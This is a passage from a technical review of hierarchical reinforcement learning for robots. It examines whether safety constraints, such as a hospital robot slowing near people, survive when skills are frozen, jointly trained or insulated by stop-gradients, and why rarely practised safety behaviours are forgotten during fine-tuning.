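The blended action may be one that no single skill would have chosen. Its mean lies between the skills' means, so if every skill keeps below 0.3 metres per second on average, the blend does too. Other constraints don't survive averaging. If one skill passes a person by steering left and another by steering right, averaging them equally can send the robot straight at the person.

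The planner's weights can also increase the variance, which is a less obvious problem. Suppose "drive" has a mean speed of 0.3 metres per second near people and a standard deviation of 0.05, so it exceeds 0.5 about once in 30,000 draws. If the planner gives "drive" a weight of 0.1 and every other skill zero, the variance grows tenfold and the speed exceeds 0.5 about once in ten draws. The planner's command here is the whole list of weights, and freezing the skills guarantees only that the same list has the same effect in the same state.

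### The price in task reward

Freezing the "drive" skill reduces the hospital robot's reward in two ways. The robot loses 0.07 whenever it slows down for a person, which the designer accepts as a result of the constraint. Freezing also preserves all the skill's other behaviors, including those that have nothing to do with people. For example, if the robot takes ramps fast only half of the time and a fast ramp would save 5 seconds, it loses an average of 0.025 per ramp.

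Li and colleagues used HiPPO, their joint training algorithm, to measure how much performance is lost overall when skills are frozen. In one test, robots that had learned six skills on flat ground had to jump over walls. Another test used six skills that had been trained to move the robot as far as possible, with a network of the kind Florensa and colleagues designed. The new task was apple gathering with an added penalty on velocity, which Li and colleagues describe as a preference for cautious behaviour. On this task, joint training and a new planner over fixed skills improved at the same rate at first, but joint training ended with higher reward.

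The experiment shows that joint training can teach fast skills to be careful when the new reward favours caution. It doesn't show whether careful skills stay careful when the new reward favours speed.

The result also shows that freezing preserves unsafe behavior as well as safe behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), one comparison method trained a low-level policy to reach nearby goals safely and put a planner on top. The low-level policy's safety cost stayed above zero throughout training, so it never became safe, and the combined agent performed poorly. Freezing that policy would have preserved its violations.

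Whether freezing lowers task reward at all depends on how well the old skills fit the new task. Peng and colleagues pretrained simulated characters to imitate walking and turning, and then compared their frozen skills with a single pretrained policy that they fine-tuned on each new task. Returns run from 0 to 1:

| New task | Frozen skills, new planner | Fine-tuned single policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged character carries a box | 0.58 | 0.32 |
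| Humanoid dribbles a ball | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| T-Rex dribbles a ball | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Four-legged "ant" runs in directions left out of pretraining | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Freezing the skills gave better performance on the hard tasks and slightly worse performance where the task needed directions that the skills had not been trained on. With three training runs per method, the gap in the last row is within the spread of the results. The methods also differ in more than freezing, since the fine-tuned policy has no planner and no separate skills. All four rows measure only task performance, not whether a constraint held.

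When a frozen library lacks a movement that the task needs, the planner may be unable to learn the task at all. One of the networks that Florensa and colleagues trained for a snake-like robot had barely learned to go backwards, and no planner on top of it learned to solve a maze that required backing up. According to *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021), a skill that leaves the planner few choices speeds up learning on the tasks it suits, while a skill that exposes many degrees of freedom suits more tasks but guides exploration less. In the paper's tests with simulated two-legged robots, the best set of skills was different for each task. The paper proposes pretraining many skills, 31 in one experiment, and letting the planner choose among them, which recovers some flexibility while keeping the skills frozen. But finer control also gives the planner more combinations that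 nobody has checked against the constraint.

### A new skill trained on the old skills' data

Vezzani, Tirumala and colleagues (2022), in *SKILLS*, try to get the benefits of both regimes. Their method, the Skill Scheduler (SkillS), keeps the old skills frozen and adds one new skill with no restrictions on what it can learn. A planner, which they call the scheduler, chooses which skill to run and for how many steps. Experience from all the skills, old and new, trains the new skill to maximise task reward. At the end, the new skill can do the task without the planner or the old skills.

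The experiments used a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks and a simulated humanoid. Of the methods compared on the arm, only SkillS learned all the tasks consistently. Stacking was hard to learn by fine-tuning the old skills, even when one of them could already lift the block, and it was also hard to learn with frozen skills and a new learned component. Much of SkillS's advantage came from running each skill for many steps at a time. The new skill alone also did better than the planner with access to every skill, and by a wider margin when the planner could use only the frozen skills.

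Vezzani and colleagues did not measure any safety constraint, so whether the new skill inherits one must be inferred from their training method. They use Critic Regularized Regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a high learned estimate of future reward. If "drive" always slowed down near people, the early recordings contain only slow passes near people, so the new skill can imitate only those. This protection is weak because the new skill also acts in the world and adds to the recordings. In a stacking experiment, the planner rarely chose the new skill at first, but began to use it more after about 2,000 episodes and eventually used it more than any other skill.

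A few fast passes could be enough to undo the constraint. Suppose slowing down near a person earns a reward of 0.80 and rushing earns 0.87. If the new skill slows down 99% of the time, its average reward is 0.8007, slightly more than slowing down earns. One version of Critic Regularized Regression imitates only actions whose estimated reward is above average, so with exact estimates it would discard every slow pass and copy the fast ones. Real estimates have errors much larger than 0.0007, so the effect would be noisier, but it would still favour rushing. The old "drive" skill would still pass any test of its constraint because it has not changed. An engineer would have to test the new skill separately, since that is the one that would run on the ward.

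### Counting violations

No published experiment seems to compare constraint violations under frozen skills with violations after joint training of the same skills. The closest hierarchical evidence comes from Lin and Brown, who counted violations with frozen skills and a planner trained on task reward alone. They used six simulated environments with speed limits or forbidden areas. The skills came from comparisons between pairs of behaviours, labelled by simulated users who wanted different things but all preferred safe behaviour. The averages below set the violations of an agent trained only for the task to 1, and the task reward of an agent that knew the safety rules to 1:

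| Agent | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on task reward only, no skills | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Trained with the true safety signal | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Frozen skills, first version | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Frozen skills, second version | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The frozen skills avoided at least 97% of the violations even though the planner had no safety signal. By the table's rough estimates, obeying the rules lowered the reward from 1.46 to 1.00, and working through frozen skills lowered it by another 7 or 8%. These numbers don't show how much of the safety came from freezing, because the planner's training also included the penalty on unusual commands and a second term that kept its actions close to recorded ones. The agent with many violations never had safe skills, so its results don't show what unfreezing safe skills would do. A direct test would unfreeze the skills, keep everything else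 the same and count the violations again.

When Lin and Brown randomly flipped some of the preference labels, the finished agents became less safe, but their task reward hardly changed. An engineer who monitored only the reward would not have noticed that the frozen skills had learned the constraint badly.

*COLLIE* (2026) also trains a planner over frozen skills. It outperforms the comparison methods on a task where a simulated running robot must reach a goal without flipping over. The new reward in that task penalises unsafe behaviour, so the planner itself is trained to avoid it.

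The closest evidence on how further training affects an existing constraint comes from agents without a planner. *SafeAdapt* (2026) trains a policy on one task, adapts it to a second and then checks whether it is still safe on the first. In one of its tests, a small grid world called Frozen Lake, the unchanged policy was perfectly safe on the first task but failed the second completely. Adaptation without protection made the policy much less safe in critical states and left it unable to complete a fully safe run on the first task. With the paper's own method, which allows only updates that keep the policy safe on the first task, the policy stayed perfectly safe there and still learned the second task well. If skills under a planner behave similarly, freezing everything gives up more learning than is necessary to keep a constraint.

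## Can training signals reach the skills through the interface, and does blocking them help?

Instead of freezing the skills completely, an engineer can leave them trainable and block some of the paths that training signals take. The interface determines which paths exist. *Backpropagation* starts from a loss, a number that training tries to lower, and works backwards through the networks to find how much each weight affected it. It does this by multiplying the slopes of all the steps between the weight and the loss. A step without a usable slope, such as picking one item from a list, ends the path.

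### Which weights receive a gradient

Suppose the hospital robot learns from new demonstrations in which an operator drives it past people at 0.8 metres per second. Near a person, "drive" now outputs a speed of 0.3 and "stop" outputs 0. If the robot moves at speed $a$, let the loss be $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 0.8)^2$, which has the slope $a - 0.8$. (In reinforcement learning the environment usually supplies no slope, but a learned estimate of future reward can take the place of the loss.)

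| Interface | Skill weights that receive a gradient | What the planner learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled index | those of the skill that ran | the result of the skill that ran |
| Soft mixture | those of every skill, scaled by mixing weight | the outputs of all skills |
| Straight-through choice | those of the chosen skill | the outputs of all skills |
| Command vector | those of the whole shared network | how the skill's output responds to the command |

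With a sampled index, the planner draws one skill at random, say "drive" with probability 0.9 and "stop" with probability 0.1. When it draws "drive", that skill receives a gradient of −0.5, which pushes its speed up, and "stop" receives no gradient. No gradient flows back through the draw, so the planner has to learn by policy gradient, as in HiPPO.

In a soft mixture, the robot's speed is a weighted average of the skills' outputs, $a = \sum_i w_i f_i$. The chain rule gives

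$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i} = w_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = f_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the robot moves at 0.27 metres per second and the slope is −0.53. "Stop" barely affects the motion but still gets a tenth of that slope. If the mixing weights stay fixed, each skill can adjust its own output, and training continues until the robot moves at 0.8, "drive" ends at about 0.88 and "stop" at about 0.065. If the planner later gives "stop" its full weight, the robot creeps forward.

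Mixing probabilities instead of speeds avoids most of this. Each skill's share of the gradient is then the probability that it produced the observed action:

$$r_i = \frac{w_i\,\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_j w_j\,\pi_j(a \mid s)}$$

If a fast pass has probability 0.1 under "drive" and 0.001 under "stop", the share of "stop" is about 0.1% instead of 10%.

A *straight-through* choice is hard when the robot acts and soft when it learns. In the basic version, which *Categorical Policies* (2025) describes for continuous control, the planner picks the option with the highest probability. The backward pass then treats this pick as if it had passed the probabilities on unchanged. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) gives a version that samples. The planner assigns each skill a score $\theta_i$, adds random noise $G_i$ from a Gumbel distribution and picks the skill with the highest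 total. For the backward pass it uses a soft version of the same choice,

$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\big((\theta + G)/\tau\big)$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. Because the robot runs only the chosen skill, only that skill's weights receive a gradient. The slope for the planner's score of skill $i$, however, involves every skill's output:

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,y_i\Big(f_i - \sum_j y_j f_j\Big)\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

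Suppose the planner picks "drive", the soft weights are 0.9 for "drive" and 0.1 for "stop", and $\tau = 1$. The slope is −0.0135 for the score of "drive" and +0.0135 for that of "stop", so training makes "drive" more likely and "stop" less likely, even though the robot didn't run "stop". The gradient is approximate because it is computed for a blend that the robot never carried out. According to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a lower temperature reduces this bias but makes the gradient noisier.

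A hard choice protects "stop" only if the planner never picks it in the relevant states. If the planner samples its choice, "stop" runs near a person one time in ten and receives the full slope of −0.8 each time. This averages −0.08 per update, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.053 it receives in the soft mixture. The same applies to a sampled index.

A command vector goes into a single network that produces every behaviour, $a = f(s, z; \theta_l)$. The skill and the command receive

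$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_l} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_l}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}$$

and the gradient of $z$ continues into the planner. Here "stop" is only a region of possible commands and has no weights of its own, which leaves it open to passive drift from updates made while the robot is driving.

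### Freezing a skill and stopping a gradient

Gradients can still pass through a frozen skill to whatever produced its input. A stop-gradient on the command keeps the skill's gradient out of the planner, but the skill's own weights can still change.

Take the "drive" skill from the previous section that moves near people at 30% of the commanded speed. Write its speed there as $kz$, where $z$ is the command and $k$ stands for the skill's weights, with $k = 0.3$ and $z = 1.0$ at the start. The slope of the loss is −0.5 for $k$ but only −0.15 for $z$. Training with small, equal steps until the robot passes people at 0.8 metres per second gives these results:

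| Arrangement | Final command $z$ | Final $k$ | Speed near people if the old command of 1.0 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen skill, gradient reaches planner | 2.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Joint training | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Stop-gradient on the command, skill trainable | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The stop-gradient changes the skill the most because, unless another signal trains the planner, the skill has to make the whole adjustment itself. The same applies to a skill that receives task reward directly, since that reward doesn't pass through the command.

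The planner again bypasses the frozen skill's constraint by raising the command, but here it uses the skill's gradients to find out how. If the command has 64 numbers, one backward pass shows how to change them all at once, while a planner that learns only from sampled commands has to find a useful combination by trial and error. A differentiable frozen skill may make it easier for the planner to find commands that nobody has tested. Capping the command at 1.0 keeps the robot with the frozen skill at 0.3, but under joint training $k$ can still rise to 0.8.

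A planner that picks from a fixed list can't search in this way. In *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) extract skills from demonstrations with the help of a language model, freeze them, and use Gumbel-Softmax to train a planner to choose among them. Because the planner's actions are skill indices, it needs no gradient from inside the skills. In a simulated household, their agent outperformed the comparison methods on five of six long tasks, while reinforcement learning from scratch succeeded on none of them. The tests measured task success but not any constraint.

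### FeUdal Networks

Besides protecting the skills, blocking gradients at the interface can keep the planner's commands meaningful. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) blocked them for this reason in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Their planner, the manager, sends a goal vector that specifies a direction in a learned space of states. Their skill network, the worker, chooses an action at every step. The whole system is differentiable, so gradients could flow from the worker's actions into the goals, but Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that goals trained this way would become internal variables with no meaning of their own.

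They update the manager by a separate rule:

$$\nabla g_t = A_t^M\, \nabla_\theta \cos\big(s_{t+c} - s_t,\; g_t(\theta)\big)$$

Here $s_{t+c} - s_t$ is the change in the learned state over the next $c$ steps, 10 in their experiments, and $A_t^M$ is the manager's advantage. If the agent earned more reward than expected, the goal turns towards the direction in which the agent moved. If it earned less, the goal turns away. The worker gets a bonus for following recent goals:

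$$r_t^I = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\big(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big)$$

On Atari games, a version that trained the goals with the worker's gradients and gave the worker no bonus scored significantly lower. That version made both changes at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of blocking gradients.

Vezhnevets and colleagues train the worker on the task reward plus the weighted bonus, so the task reward still reaches the worker despite the block at the goals. In the original feudal method, which Dayan and Hinton proposed in 1993, the lower level never received the task reward. When Vezhnevets and colleagues removed that reward from the worker, the agent did better than the other altered versions but worse than the full system.

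This difference could matter for a constraint. The bonus depends on the direction of movement, not its size. If the hospital robot's state space recorded only its position, a slow pass in the right direction would earn as much bonus per step as a fast one, so a "drive" skill trained on the bonus alone would have no incentive to rush. Adding the delivery reward would restore the 0.07 advantage for rushing. Passive drift could happen in both versions. The experiments used video games and 3D mazes and included no safety constraint, so this remains an inference from the formulas.

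The levels are also not fully separated, because the manager and worker share the network that processes the image. When the worker's training changes that network, it changes the manager's input too.

Constraints are easier to check when goals have a stable meaning. An engineer can send the same goal before and after training and compare the robot's speed near people. If gradients have changed the commands, the same vector may no longer correspond to the same movement.

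### Helix

Figure's *Helix*, a 2025 system for humanoid robots, lets gradients pass through the interface. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters runs 7 to 9 times a second and condenses the scene and the instruction into one vector. A controller with 80 million parameters uses this vector and the camera images to send commands to the upper body 200 times a second. Figure trained the two parts together on about 500 hours of demonstrations by human operators. The loss compares the robot's actions with the operators', and its gradients flow from the controller through the vector into the larger model.

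Nothing in this arrangement keeps the vector's meaning fixed, so training can change it whenever that helps reproduce the demonstrations. The robots picked up thousands of objects they hadn't encountered in training, so the larger model evidently retained useful general knowledge despite the gradients. Figure reports no comparison with blocked gradients and no test of a constraint. It mentions pretraining only for the controller's vision network, so the controller probably had no earlier skill whose constraint the training could have removed.

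Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (2026) describes the successor, which adds a third layer below these two. This layer has 10 million parameters. It turns the controller's targets for each joint into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, so losses from demonstrations on real robots probably never reached it. The controller still depends on the vision-language model's output, but Figure doesn't specify whether gradients still flow between them. Figure credits the bottom layer with smooth, safe and stable movement, but this concerns balance, not distance from people.

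In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of robot models, Kadam and Parsa (2026) identify three patterns. One is this kind of jointly trained pair, and another is a single network. In the third, a planner passes commands that a person can read, such as a text subtask or a path drawn on the camera image, to a separately trained policy, and no gradient crosses the interface.

### Knowledge insulation

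The most detailed test of blocked gradients is in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model it describes combines a *backbone*, a vision-language model already trained on web images and text, with an *action expert*, a smaller network that starts with random weights and turns noise into a sequence of 50 continuous robot actions. If the expert's gradients flow into the backbone, they can damage what the backbone has learned. In one example, an operator told a robot running π0, an earlier model with this problem, to put a spoon into a bin, but it picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

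The two networks interact only in their attention layers. In attention, each position in the input computes a *query* and compares it with the *keys* of other positions. It then takes an average of their *values*, weighted by how well the keys match. With $b$ for the backbone, $a$ for the action expert and sg for stop-gradient, the action expert computes

$$[\,P_{ab}\;\;P_{aa}\,] = \mathrm{softmax}\big([\,Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b^\top)\;\;\; Q_a K_a^\top\,] + A_a\big)$$

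$$E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and the mask $A_a$ determines which positions are accessible. $P_{ab}$ holds the weights the expert gives to the backbone's positions, and $P_{aa}$ holds those it gives to its own. The backbone computes $E_b = P_{bb}V_b$ from its own positions alone. Information from the backbone reaches the expert through both keys and values, so the method needs a stop-gradient on each. The stop-gradients don't change the expert's output, but they prevent its loss from changing the backbone.

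The backbone still has to learn about robots, so Driess and colleagues convert the demonstrated actions into discrete tokens, similar to words, and train the backbone to predict them. They also keep training it on image captions, questions about images and object locations. They write that the block makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions directly.

Their comparisons vary these ingredients on real robots:

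| Version | Expert's gradients reach the backbone? | Backbone learns from action tokens? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge insulation | no | yes | best results on the real-robot tasks, good instruction following |
| Joint training | yes | yes | trouble following instructions when putting items in a drawer |
| π0 | yes | no | poor instruction following, much slower training |
| Frozen backbone | no | no | 0% performance |

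Freezing the backbone fails completely and insulating it gives the best results, even though both keep the expert's gradients out of the backbone. The backbone's original training included no robot data, so its frozen features lack information that the expert needs. An insulated backbone can learn that information from the action tokens. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance at clearing a table.

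Even without a stop-gradient, the robot followed instructions well when joint training included the vision-language data. Removing this data hurt instruction following most in the version without a stop-gradient. The data was also especially important for handling objects absent from the robot's training. But Kadam and Parsa report a weaker effect in a related model, π0.5. In that model, web data helped mainly with objects outside the robot data, and its effect on overall task success wasn't statistically significant.

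The real-robot results come from only 10 episodes per task and model. On DROID, a public set of tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09, so the ranges overlap. On the long tasks of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the insulated model succeeded 85.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a competing method. Driess and colleagues note that their robot still sometimes ignores instructions, probably because of correlations in the training data.

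The method protects the upper model from the lower one, but the "drive" skill needs the reverse. The action expert starts from random weights, so it has no constraint to lose, and the action loss trains all of it. The training imitates demonstrations and doesn't reward breaking a limit, and the tests measure instruction following rather than safety. The result would be relevant to a constraint if the robot received it as an instruction, such as "slow down near people". A robot that ignores "pick up the spoon" might ignore that too, but the experiments didn't test this.

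### Later uses of knowledge insulation

Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026), in *FineART*, apply insulation to a model that is closer to a planner with skills. It first predicts the next subtask in words and then produces the movements for it. They tested insulation with and without training on subtasks, using six tasks for a two-armed robot and 150 trials for each version:

| | Success with insulation | Success without insulation |
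|---|---|---|
| With subtask training | 28.0% | 24.7% |
| Without subtask training | 26.0% | 17.3% |

The average for each version has a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points. The 3.3-point gain could easily be noise, and even the 8.7-point gain is less than two standard errors of the difference. The effect also varied by task. With subtask training, insulation raised success at sorting tools from 12% to 28% but lowered success at folding a towel from 44% to 32%. Choghari and colleagues conclude that both insulation and subtask training are necessary to maintain general knowledge, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

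Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LabVLA*, use the same idea for simulated laboratory robots. They pass the backbone's output through a stop-gradient before it reaches the action expert:

$$v = g_\theta\big(x_\tau, \tau, q, \Pi(\mathrm{sg}(H))\big)$$

$H$ is the backbone's output, $\Pi$ is a projection that fits it to the expert's size, $q$ is the robot's state, and $x_\tau$ is a partly noisy action sequence at stage $\tau$. The action loss trains the projection $\Pi$ and the expert $g_\theta$, while token losses train the backbone. The model trained this way had the highest average success on six laboratory operations, 71.1% compared with 63.3% for π0. The two models also differ in their backbone and training data, so the gap can't be attributed to insulating the backbone from the action loss.

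Their data happens to include a safety limit, because the program that generates the demonstrations rejects any step with a forbidden collision. The robot therefore learns only from movements without one. Insulation wouldn't protect this limit in the action expert if engineers later trained the model on less careful demonstrations, because the new action loss would reach the expert's weights directly, just as the demonstrations at 0.8 metres per second reach "drive".

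To protect "drive" as Driess and colleagues protect their backbone, an engineer would have to keep the delivery reward's gradient out of the skill and train the skill on another signal, such as its original reward, including the penalty for rushing, applied in the states that arise in the new task. In the children's ward, "drive" could then learn to slow down for smaller people, which a frozen skill can't do. But it would learn to take ramps faster only if doing so already increased its original reward.

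## Why are rarely used safety behaviours forgotten first?

Training the "drive" skill on its original reward during a new task can correct its behaviour only in states the robot enters. A constraint that matters in rare states may get no correction, so passive drift can weaken it unnoticed.

### The loss of rehearsal

Suppose the hospital robot's original training also penalised falls, and "drive" learned to turn back 2 metres from the top of a staircase and to brake hard if the robot ever gets within half a metre. Turning back works so well that the robot almost never gets that close, so when engineers train it on a new task, the data contain next to no hard braking. Updates for corridors and ramps still change weights that the braking depends on, and nothing in the data corrects those changes. The robot doesn't fall during this time, because it still turns back early. If further updates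 weaken the turning back too, the robot reaches the edge with a braking response that hasn't been trained since the original training and won't be corrected until after the first fall.

Slowing down near people doesn't keep the robot away from them, so the robot practises slowing at every encounter. A new task of night deliveries through empty corridors would end that practice. Encounters also help preserve the behaviour only if the reward penalises mistakes, and the delivery reward penalises falling but not rushing near people.

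The drift formula gives a rough idea of how much practice a constraint needs. Suppose that updates for other states raise the logit of the unsafe action by a steady amount $\delta$ per update. In the trigger states, which make up a share $d^*$ of the training data, the unsafe action lowers the expected reward by $B$. If $p$ is the probability of the unsafe action there, the reward pushes its logit down by about $\alpha d^* p(1-p)B$ per update. The two effects balance when

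$$p(1-p) = \frac{\delta}{\alpha\, d^* B}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\delta = 0.0001$ and $B = 0.2$, if trigger states make up 10% of the data, the rate of unsafe actions in those states settles at 0.5%. If they make up 1%, it settles at about 5%. At 0.1%, the right-hand side is 0.5, but $p(1-p)$ can't exceed 0.25, so the rate keeps rising for as long as the drift lasts. Real drift usually slows down once the agent has learned the new task. The total number of violations is almost the same in the first two cases, about 5 in every 10,000 states, so an engineer who tracks only the total wouldn't see that a violation has become ten times more likely in each trigger state.

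### Near and far states

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough experiments on this kind of forgetting. It divides the states of a new task into near states, which the agent visits from the start, and far states, which it can reach only by getting through the near ones. An agent may already behave well in the far states when fine-tuning begins, then lose that ability while it is still learning to handle the near ones.

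They describe two ways this can happen. In a *state coverage gap*, the pretrained policy handles the far states well but has never learned the near ones. In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the policy is a slightly flawed copy of an expert and does reasonably well everywhere. But its small errors add up, so it rarely gets as far as the expert did, and training concentrates on the near states.

One of their toy problems is simple enough to work through by hand. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. It observes the number $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back, and its logit for stepping right is $wo + b$, where $o$ is the observation. It starts with weights trained only on the way back. An update that raises the logit on the way out by $1 + c^2$ also raises it on the way back by

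$$K = (-c)(c) + 1 \cdot 1 = 1 - c^2$$

When $c = 0.1$, 98% of the change falls on the way back, where it is wrong, and when $c = 1$, none does. As this suggests, Wołczyk and colleagues found more forgetting for smaller $c$. Forgetting also grew as they moved the apple further away, because the agent then completed the outward trip less often and so practised the return less.

Such losses can be permanent. In an even smaller problem, with two states and one shared weight, training settled on a policy worth 2.22 when a policy worth 10 was available.

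### What plain fine-tuning forgot

In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player moves through a series of rooms full of traps. Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent on the part of the game that begins with Room 7, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from the first room. At intervals they placed it directly in Room 7 to test whether it could still earn a coin, pick up a new item or leave by a different exit. Its success rate fell considerably while it was learning the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 by itself, but never returned to the pretrained level.

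In the robot experiment, a simulated arm had to complete four stages in order. It had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall, and push an object around a wall ("push-wall"). The pretrained policy had reached 100% success on the last two stages but had not learned the first two. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success on push-wall had fallen to zero, though it still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions. After 500,000 steps, those probabilities had collapsed too. The agent later relearned push-wall with a different policy. It learned the four stages hardly any better than an agent that started from random weights.

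Each stage had its own output layer, which the network used only during that stage. Training on the hammer therefore did not change the output layer for push-wall, and the damage presumably came from changes to the layers that all the stages shared. Separate outputs for "drive" and "grasp" on top of a shared network might protect "drive" just as poorly. Larger networks did not clearly help, although some recovered faster.

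The third test, in the dungeon game *NetHack*, shows an imperfect cloning gap. The starting policy imitated a rule-based program and scored over 5,000 points. Plain fine-tuning reduced this to 647, less than the 776 of an agent trained from scratch. One lost ability was solving a puzzle level that gives no immediate reward but unlocks useful equipment. Wołczyk and colleagues explain that the agent turned to strategies that gave rewards sooner, so this loss looks partly like active removal. Methods that rehearse old behaviour or penalise changes to it prevented much of the forgetting in these tests.

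### Would a constraint go the same way?

All of these results concern task skills, measured by success rates and game scores. None of the agents had a constraint to lose. The mechanism is the same for skills and constraints, because the formula for drift includes only shared weights and how often states occur. But there are reasons to expect constraints to survive better than skills in some respects and worse in others.

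A constraint may be less fragile than a task skill because it often depends on fewer decisions. Pushing an object around a wall might take 50 correct movements in a row, and if each goes right 90% of the time, the whole series succeeds only about once in 200 attempts. After the same amount of damage, a robot trained to slow down near people would still do so for 90% of them, although that rate would be far too low for a constraint involving stairs.

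Forgotten safety behaviours are likely to be harder to recover than skills that earn reward. The agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* improved again in Room 7 because it needed to get through that room to earn more reward. If the delivery reward doesn't depend on slowing down in busy corridors, an agent that returns to one won't relearn the habit and may lose what is left of it.

Similarity between states also affects forgetting, and it probably puts constraints at a disadvantage. Wołczyk and colleagues placed copies of the two familiar robot stages before the originals and shifted every observation in the copies by a constant. A shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 caused total forgetting. The copies required the same behaviour as the originals, so training on a very close copy also rehearsed the original. A constraint requires different behaviour in a state that may look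 almost ordinary, since a corridor with a person in it looks much like an empty one. This is closer to the apple problem, where the agent had to move in opposite directions and similar observations made the forgetting worse.

### Avoiding danger and then forgetting it

Two other studies are more closely related to safety. In the first, *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) trained deep Q-networks. These networks estimate the future reward of each action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The networks train on experience from a *replay buffer*, a store that discards its oldest entries.

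In one test game, a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, the reward per turn equals the position, and falling off either end stops the game. A good policy climbs until it is near the right edge and then steps back. The agents learned this quickly, but with further training they came to move right every turn and fell off. The reward did not train this step back away, because a fall forfeits all later reward. In a second test, balancing a pole on a cart, the agents settled into a constant, nonzero failure rate.

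Lipton and colleagues argue that an agent forgets to avoid falls because it has succeeded in avoiding them. Once it stops falling, the records of falls eventually leave the buffer. On the hill, the remaining records all come from places where being further right gives more reward. The researchers also argue that a larger penalty for falling doesn't help, because the penalty disappears with the records of falls.

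Their remedy is a second network, the fear model $F$, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. It trains on a separate store that keeps the states leading up to every past catastrophe. The value that the main network learns to predict then becomes

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. (Discounting is left out.) On the hill, agents with a fear model learned to stop falling altogether.

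When Lipton and colleagues replayed the catastrophic states more often, without a fear model, the agent did no better than the ordinary one, so missing records are probably not the whole problem. They conclude that the agent needs a notion of a danger zone around the catastrophe. With the pole, a warning 5 moves ahead came too late to prevent the failure, and they had to extend it to 20. This suggests that records of the hospital robot's collisions may help little unless they also cover the approach, when the robot still has time to slow down. The agents in this study had no planner. They also learned to avoid danger in the same training run in which they forgot it, so the study didn't test a constraint from earlier training.

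The second study, *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024), infers an unknown constraint from demonstrations. The method alternates between two steps. First, it trains a policy to maximise reward under the constraint learned so far. Then it trains a constraint network to distinguish the states in the demonstrations, which are all allowed, from the states the policy visits. States that only the policy visits are probably forbidden.

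As the policy improves, it stops entering the forbidden region, so the constraint network no longer receives data from there. Once the policy nearly matches the demonstrations, the network also gets contradictory labels for almost identical states. Peng and Billard call this "constraint forgetting". They illustrate it with an earlier method, maximum entropy constraint learning, on a task where a simulated robot must go around an obstacle. By iteration 18, the network had marked most of the obstacle as forbidden. At iteration 26, with the policy close to the demonstrations, it no longer marked part of that region as forbidden, and by iteration 30 the policy was cutting into the obstacle.

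That sequence comes from a single illustrated run, but Peng and Billard also tested their own method with and without a memory of states that earlier iterations had judged forbidden. Without the memory, the overlap between the learned and the true forbidden region kept oscillating over five runs on the same task. The memory made little difference on a task with a simple straight wall.

This study measured a constraint directly, but in a separate network that was still learning the constraint. A finished skill has no contradictory labels to learn from unless the new training supplies them. The first half of the problem does carry over to "drive", since obeying the constraint removes the data that would maintain it.

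### Does learning from one's own actions reduce forgetting?

A study of larger models has more hopeful results. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, which imitates a fixed set of examples, with on-policy reinforcement learning, which uses only actions that the current policy has just produced.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in a simulated robot experiment. For supervised fine-tuning, another robot model supplied ten successful demonstrations for each of 100 starting positions of the can. For reinforcement learning, the robot learned from its own attempts, with a reward only for success and no penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. They then tested whether the robot could still open and close drawers. They trained many versions with different settings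 and compared the best trade-offs between the new skill and the old one that each method achieved. Reinforcement learning improved the robot's ability to pick up the can with little loss of its ability to use drawers, whereas supervised fine-tuning improved the first but worsened the second. They found the same pattern in three tests on language models.

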